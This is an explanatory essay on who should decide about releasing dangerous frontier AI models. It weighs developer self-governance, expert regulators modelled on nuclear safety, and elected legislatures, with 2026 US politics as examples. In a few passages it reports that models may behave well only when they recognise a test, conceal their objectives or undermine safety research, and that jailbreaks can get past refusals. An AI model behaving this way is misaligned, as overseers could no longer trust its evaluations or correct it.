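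Under this system, CAISI would have tested Astra before September. If it had found the safeguards too weak, OpenAI could have published that finding, explained why it disagreed and released the model anyway. Journalists, customers and legislators could then have challenged that explanation, and OpenAI could have faced consequences for overruling a public warning if harm followed.

OpenAI's blueprint can be read consistently as a proposal that governments write general rules and companies apply them to particular products. US carmakers, for example, certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if they do not. But the government writes those standards, whereas the blueprint contains no public limit on acceptable risk. A developer would have to explain why the remaining risk was "appropriately managed", so it would still be deciding how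 much danger other people should accept.

Two further provisions favour the developer. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for its evaluation, even for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. This would prevent the agency from holding up a product indefinitely, but it would also let a government weaken the safeguard by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI also wants preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. New York's legislature once voted to prohibit releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. With preemption, no state could impose such a ban unless Congress allowed it.

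OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a federal authority should license the most powerful systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Sam Altman e i rischi dell'IA*. Such an authority could refuse a licence, a power that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint does not give CAISI. The blueprint does allow CAISI to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, so OpenAI has not ruled out a stronger agency in the future.

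In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei instead called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face incident, the danger of large groups of misaligned AI agents, and AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Fladgate's summary, he proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

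Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, promising evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay and suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. Evaluators with this access could check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust, such as how often monitoring fails, though a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. To change a decision, an evaluator who finds a problem would also need either the authority to stop the release or the freedom to tell someone who has it.

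Anthropic made no similar promise to slow down on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. This follows from the argument that a careful company achieves little by falling behind careless ones. It also means that Anthropic continues at a pace its chief executive has publicly described as too fast.

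OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI and the agency it gives people, Reuters reported on 5 October in *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse if it meant that a single laboratory controlled the technology and handed out its benefits. He expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. But OpenAI still rejects extreme risks such as a serious loss of control, Kanchwala reports in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*.

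Any decision-maker, including an elected one, would have to accept some harm, and Altman stated his view openly, where others can argue with it. But his view is about how to weigh one person's benefit against another's loss, and running an AI company gives him no special expertise in that. His objection to control by a single laboratory also does not settle who should decide on a release. When OpenAI made Astra widely available, many people could use it, but OpenAI alone had decided for them and for everyone an attacker might target with it.

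### Commercial pressure

The most common objection is that developers profit from the releases they are judging. Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because US law penalises companies that mislead investors. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, and include the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and could not guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. It also acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models, whose capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

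Anthropic's financial commitments make stopping expensive. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. Missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. The Common Dreams article argues that such contracts discourage any pause, and that once pension funds own the shares, millions of investors will also have a reason to oppose one. The article was based on press reports of an earlier draft, which gave a lower total.

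The prospectus also weakens the claim that developers know their models best. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure how well models are aligned may decline as they get better at concealing their objectives. New models could also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer may therefore know more about its models than any outsider and still not know enough to judge how dangerous they are.

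Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. These passages show what Anthropic considers possible but give little indication of how likely it is. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger to look like a normal business.

Defenders can point out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason. By Mowshowitz's count, it also has about $131 billion, which would help it through a pause. That is only about a sixth of its computing commitments, however. Defenders can also point to OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The objection is that the public has to rely on developers to put safety first when doing so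 costs them the most.

### Who can remove the people in charge

Voters can remove a government that misjudges a danger, but they have no such power over a company. Even Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little power over it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a majority of directors ordinarily could. However, the trust may not firmly control that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects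 three of seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Anthropic's defenders would say that this structure addresses the worry about commercial pressure. Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can refuse a profitable release, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangement as a way to keep investor pressure from interfering with the company's mission. Giving shareholders more power might well make releases less cautious. But the arrangement also protects the founders from everyone else, and the public elects neither the founders nor the trustees.

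People outside a company have other ways to influence it. Customers can leave, employees can resign and speak out, and victims can sue. Anthropic's customers, for example, can cut their spending fairly quickly. But customers mostly want capable models, and people who never use AI can't take their business elsewhere.

### Rules that favour established companies

In September, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors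 out.

Safety rules can have this effect even when the people who write them mean well. Testing and audits cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small developer's revenue. Companies may also choose tests that suit their own models and methods. An agreement among companies to slow down poses a more direct problem, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from jointly holding back better products.

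Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, so it has its own interest in the outcome. A slowdown that prevented a catastrophe would also be worth some loss of competition. OpenAI says its proposals would apply only to the most capable systems and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Such rules would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to build a frontier model. If a public body had to approve the standards, as with FINRA, that newcomer would have somewhere to object, but the three companies' September plan does not include this step.

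## The view that an independent expert body should decide

An independent agency would take the decision away from companies without requiring politicians to rule on every release. Legislators would set the agency's goals, and its specialists would decide whether a particular model was safe enough. Hassabis's proposed standards body shares some of these features but would get most of its money from industry.

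Supporters argue first that it is technically difficult to judge how dangerous a model is. Judging the safeguards on Astra, for example, meant working out whether test answers had leaked into its training data and whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Few legislators could do this, and a committee that debated every new model would soon fall behind. A permanent agency could build up the skill over years, and it could see confidential results from several developers, which no single developer can.

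An agency may also resist short-term pressure better than a minister. With an election coming, a minister has a reason to approve a popular product whose dangers could take years to appear, or to block a safe one after frightening headlines. Companies can also lobby the minister over a single decision and promise to create jobs in return. Officials who serve fixed terms and apply published criteria are harder to sway, although a company can still influence them through the information it supplies or the prospect of a job after they leave the agency.

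A single agency would also be more consistent. If it applied the same limit to every developer, no company could get ahead by accepting more risk.

### From a nuclear safety goal to a reactor design

Public inquiries did much to shape Britain's limits on nuclear risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wanted the public, experts and Parliament to be able to respond to them. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. It then published the comments it received, a second inquiry examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992.

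The approach sorts risks into three groups. Some are so great that the regulator should refuse them, and some are so small that they need no further precautions. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now does this work, puts the upper boundary for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year and the lower one at 1 in 1,000,000. The upper boundary for workers is 1 in 1,000. When HSE wrote its document, traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, or roughly 1 in 11,000.

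In ONR's own text, these figures limit one person's risk of dying in a year. Ziosi and colleagues give the unit as "per plant-year", which would make them limits on how often a plant may kill somebody. For accidents, ONR adds up the risk to that person from every facility on the site, so a second reactor on the same site does not double the risk that a neighbour may be exposed to.

An engineer cannot design a pump to a limit on a person's risk of death, so ONR translates the limit into more specific targets. The table shows some of them. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. The legal limit for a member of the public from a site's normal operation is 1 mSv a year.

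| What the target covers | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| One person off the site: risk of death from all accidents there | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| One facility: accidents that give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| One facility: accidents that give someone off the site 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
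| One fault, expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years: dose to anyone off the site | 10 mSv | 0.01 mSv |
| The whole site: accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The targets for a single facility follow from the limit for one person. A facility that only just met all the upper levels for dose would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of the limit for the site, which allows for the risk from other facilities there.

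The target for a single fault affects individual pieces of equipment. Engineers list the faults that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. For each one, they assume that a further component fails, that other equipment is out of service for maintenance, and that someone stays where the dose is highest. If the calculated dose is too high, the designer has to improve the protection or otherwise justify the design. The operating rules for the finished plant come from the same analysis. Documents from EDF Energy show that the designers of the UK EPR reactor adopted the regulator's targets as their design objectives.

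A plant that meets the targets may still not be safe enough. In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR notes that its risk framework has no legal status. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so even after reaching the lower level they must make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. An old plant whose risk is above the upper level may keep running for a time if there is no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly. ONR also tells inspectors to avoid arguments about refining a calculation until the result falls just inside a target.

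Copying the limit for one person directly into AI regulation would be a mistake, because a frontier model could endanger everyone, while only people near a nuclear site face its full risk. If all eight billion people faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, the expected annual toll would be 800,000 deaths, and even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean 8,000. An AI regulator would also need a limit like the one in the table's last row, for events that kill many people at once.

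### Who sets the limit in other industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. They found that in all four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough, and government or third-party inspectors check. In AI, by contrast, the private sector mostly governs itself.

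Agencies in different countries sometimes set different limits for the same risk. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US regulator requires each reactor's yearly risk of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000, while the French threshold is ten times stricter. Experts in both countries understand reactors well, so the difference is unlikely to be purely technical and may partly reflect how much each country will pay for extra safety.

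Behrens and Özcan chose industries with well-developed safety systems, which have had decades to mature. They also point out that safety rules often arrived late. The United States passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam two years earlier. The comparison shows that it is unusual to let a company set its own limit on public danger, but not that an AI agency could measure danger as well as a nuclear agency can.

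### What AI experts want

Few AI experts think either companies or governments should set the limits alone, according to a survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, of whom 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

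Participants clearly supported only one option for setting thresholds, a panel that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (average score 1.08). They were almost exactly neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03). Governments alone scored −0.42, and companies for now with governments taking over later scored −1.03. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest average of all 98 statements.

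The survey did not include an independent expert agency among the options, so it does not show whether participants would have preferred one to a panel. They did want outside checks, and rated accredited third parties (1.28) above state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) for verifying whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also wanted developers to notify an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold, though participants from the private sector were much less keen (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else).

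Participants rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the public lowest (0.66) when asked who should give advice on thresholds. About a quarter of participants worked in academia, so some were rating their own institutions. Fewer than 130 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

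### What an AI regulator would lack

A new agency could not simply apply nuclear methods to AI. Nuclear engineers trace an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its consequences, and assign a probability to each step. Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of modelling as still at an early stage for frontier AI. Some first attempts exist, including nine models of cyberattack risk, but there is little or no historical data on rare disasters and none relevant to a loss of control.

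Independent testing is underdeveloped as well. Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how outside assessors should test a model, how much access they need or what should happen to their results. Assessors who see only a model's outputs can miss dangers, but deeper access may expose the developer's secrets. In some early audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

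A public agency could solve part of this problem. Ziosi and colleagues discuss proposals for regulators to keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies. Auditors would be paid from pooled or public money and have a legal right to publish critical findings. These measures would make the evidence more trustworthy but would not create a reliable way to turn test results into a probability of disaster.

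### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The US and British governments both have expert bodies that test AI models, but neither body can license a model the way ONR licenses a reactor.

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and has a budget of $10 million a year. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it has no permanent director. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

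CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two unnamed former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help run the centre. Critics told AP they feared the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer link to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Even if it did, CAISI would lose some of the protection from political pressure that is a main reason for having an expert agency.

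The public cannot easily check CAISI's work either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. ONR, by contrast, publishes the targets its inspectors use. Congress could make CAISI's position more secure. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

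The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has roughly $80 million a year, according to AP. It tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and can warn them or advise ministers, but it has no legal power to forbid a release.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had much stronger protection even in the early 1990s. The commission that oversaw HSE included people nominated by industry, but the law barred it from telling HSE how to decide a particular licence. Unless a minister issued a specific direction, HSE could grant or refuse a licence without interference from government departments or power companies. Ministers still had to answer to Parliament for nuclear safety. An AI agency could have similar protection, but only if a legislature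 passed a law providing it.

### Dahl's argument against guardianship

The main objection to expert rule would apply even to a well-funded and fully independent agency. Robert Dahl set it out in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), which contrasts democracy with "guardianship", an idea dating back to Plato of rule by people whose superior knowledge supposedly entitles them to govern. Dahl thought Americans had come close to accepting guardianship for nuclear strategy, because a small group of officials and specialists made decisions that voters hardly discussed.

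Dahl argued that technical skill is not enough to justify this kind of power. Guardians would also need to know which goals are right and have the will to pursue them. A physicist can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but cannot use physics to determine whether it is right to threaten the city, or how great a risk of war is worth running to deter an enemy. Dahl held that the physicist has no more authority on those questions than any other citizen.

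A virologist's training helps her estimate whether an AI model would make an epidemic more likely, but it doesn't help her decide how much of that danger other people should accept. Even the estimate can involve value judgements.

HSE took a similar view of its own work, writing in its 1992 revision that final judgements about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone", but for the people who bear the risk. It thought society should settle such questions through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. It acknowledged that many experts disagreed because they thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp.

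Defenders of expert agencies can reply that voters have no special moral insight either and may misunderstand the facts. Dahl's argument still shows that anyone who claims the right to decide for everyone needs a better reason than technical knowledge, though it does not show that the public would choose well.

### Can legislators set the goal and experts apply it?

Dahl accepted that citizens could delegate some decisions to experts, as a patient relies on a doctor, so long as the citizens kept the final say. This suggests a division of labour in which elected representatives decide how much danger is acceptable and an agency judges whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

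The Bank of England works roughly this way. The government sets a target for inflation, currently 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Official statistics show the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when the Bank misses its target.

The division is less clear in nuclear safety. Parliament required operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" and left officials to work out the figures. But the officials published them, and engineers can estimate much of the risk from equipment failure rates. Legislators can therefore find out roughly what level of safety the regulator enforces.

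Even if legislators set the limit on risk from AI, the agency might have to choose between estimates that support opposite decisions, and that choice would determine the outcome. Suppose a legislature copied the British target for large accidents and barred any model from adding more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills at least 100 people. The median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply that AI as good as the best virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. That is 1,200 times the limit, for a far deadlier event. The comparison is rough, because the British target covers one nuclear site and the survey covers the whole world, but an agency that believed the median would have to demand much stronger safeguards or refuse a release. An agency that gave more weight to the trial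 in which AI gave novices no significant benefit in the laboratory might approve the same model.

Nuclear regulators have a partial answer, because they do not rely on probabilities alone. They also assume that one component has failed and check whether the rest of the plant can cope, which tests the design without calculating the overall risk. An AI agency could similarly assume, for example, that a jailbreak has got past a model's refusals, and require the developer to show that a separate safeguard would still stop the attack. Testers could check this without knowing how likely an attack was.

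This would make delegation more workable, but attackers are harder to guard against than faulty pumps. Attackers look for weaknesses, and a single trick may defeat several safeguards at once. The agency would also have to decide how many failures a developer must plan for, and each extra layer of protection costs money or makes the model less useful.

Legislators could settle some of these questions in advance, including who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is uncertain, requiring developers to show that a model is safe will keep some useful models off the market, while requiring the agency to show that a model is dangerous will let some dangerous ones through. Deciding which mistake is worse requires no knowledge of virology or software, so there is no technical reason to leave that choice to the agency.

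## The view that elected governments and voters should decide

Many people want elected politicians to have the final say over dangerous AI models, as Parliament does over nuclear safety in Britain. They mainly argue that nobody should expose a whole population to danger without approval from representatives it can vote out. In a press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said billionaires must not settle the future of AI "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". He wants workers, parents, scientists and the rest of the public to decide it.

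Elections also let the public punish a government for being too permissive or too strict. It could lose office for allowing a dangerous model or for keeping a useful medicine from patients.

Another advantage of law is that it binds every developer. Meta could stay out of the industry's planned Standards Authority, and Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, but neither could opt out of a law. A company that stops work for safety reasons falls behind its rivals unless a law makes them stop too.

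A voter chooses one candidate to deal with taxes, wars, health care and AI, yet the winner can claim support for everything in the programme. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big test of whether voters could send a clear message about AI.

### The two funding networks

Two rival networks of super PACs tried to influence who would write AI law. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has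 significant backing from Anthropic.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. One tracker found $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, less than these two figures combined. Spending on state races may explain part of the gap, since Leading the Future put more than $2 million into the Florida governor's race. NDTV Profit reported soon after the vote that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 had won, with two races still uncalled.

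Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. He finished second, even though he had more AI money on his side than against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that these voters opposed regulation.

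Two candidates who had worked on state AI laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, won that state's 8th district. Wiener's win is weak evidence of national opinion, since San Francisco is one of the country's most Democratic cities. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Rutinel won a competitive seat from the Republicans after making his record on AI law central to his campaign. However, the Colorado law mainly concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so even his victory was not a vote on catastrophic risk.

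The industry's most expensive general-election defeat came in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

Democrats did well almost everywhere, though. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. If AI policy had decided those races, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

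The results show that politicians of both parties think restricting AI can win votes. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, backed state regulations that its funders opposed. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice, although the poll did not separate the two. These findings give Congress a reason to act, but they do not establish how much danger it should accept.

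### Data centres on the ballot

Ballot measures put one issue to voters at a time. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Trackers disagree about the number. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a total of 41 measures, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

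Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra review of certain industrial projects, as Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data-centre development, and citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

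The measures ranged from permanent bans to temporary pauses and limits on size. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

Most of the campaigns were about the effects of living near a data centre. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming communities. A voter could support a local building ban because of these worries without objecting to the release of GPT-6 Astra, or could fear Astra and still think the ban was pointless.

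A limit on data centres could still affect model safety, because developers need computing power to train larger models. Sanders had already linked the two issues in March 2026. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

Local bans have so far had little effect on total data centre capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while another 38 gigawatts should start operating by 2027. If one town refuses a data centre, the company can look for another. Voters can use bans to keep data centres away from their homes, but not to control the models that companies train elsewhere.

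### Which voters should decide?

States can regulate powerful AI models directly, and much of the industry wants Congress to limit that power through preemption. Companies mainly argue that one set of rules is cheaper and clearer than fifty. But preemption also determines which electorate decides how much danger is acceptable. If Congress sets a ceiling, representatives of the whole country can stop Californians from requiring more safety than other Americans want. If it sets a floor, every state gets a minimum level of protection and can add to it.

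At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

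There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so a strict Californian law may change what people in Texas can use, and Texans cannot vote out California's legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. But he objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

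Congress has so far refused to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Republican lawmakers tried again to block them that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

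In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the executive had this power, it could override laws that elected state legislatures had passed and that Congress had declined to override.

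By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. The leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on the largest developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of changes that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

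Trahan's version has a better chance in the House, which Democrats will control from January. Under it, someone would still have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal law. A state might, for example, require more audits but fewer incident reports, and people could reasonably disagree about which rules protect the public better.

### Bills to stop a dangerous model

The most far-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, broadly defined as AI more capable than people, and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils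 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This approval would in effect be a licence. A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

The effect of the ban would depend on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some existing models arguably match people across a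 broad range of tasks, so a ban that used the summary's wording could cover products people use today.

An official would have to interpret the definition and test models against it, so even this bill would rely on experts. Sanders says the most knowledgeable scientists in the country should develop the safety rules. Congress would directly decide one question of acceptable risk by ruling out superintelligence, whatever its benefits. It would delegate most of the other questions.

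Other proposals would let an official intervene under narrower conditions. The table draws on the sponsors' summary and on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bills.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before deployment, if the model lacks approval, and at any stage if it counts as superintelligence |
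| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The Secretary of Commerce | When developing, deploying or internally using the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | When AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |

The word "imminent" could make the FRONTIER Act's power hard to use. A model that raised the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by one percentage point would be extremely dangerous by the standards of nuclear regulation, but a court might not call the danger imminent. The Kill Switch Act's power would apply even later, once a catastrophic incident had begun.

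Some legislators want the law to address acceptable risk more directly. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan set out to define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a bill that would have government-chosen testers check models before release. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican like Maloy, has proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

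None of these bills will pass easily. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump and the new Congress both won elections, two years apart, so each can claim to speak for the public.

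### Can legislatures act quickly enough?

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law more than three years after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing authority. OpenAI, by contrast, released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it.

Members of Congress complain about the delay too. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Lau and colleagues report that after the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

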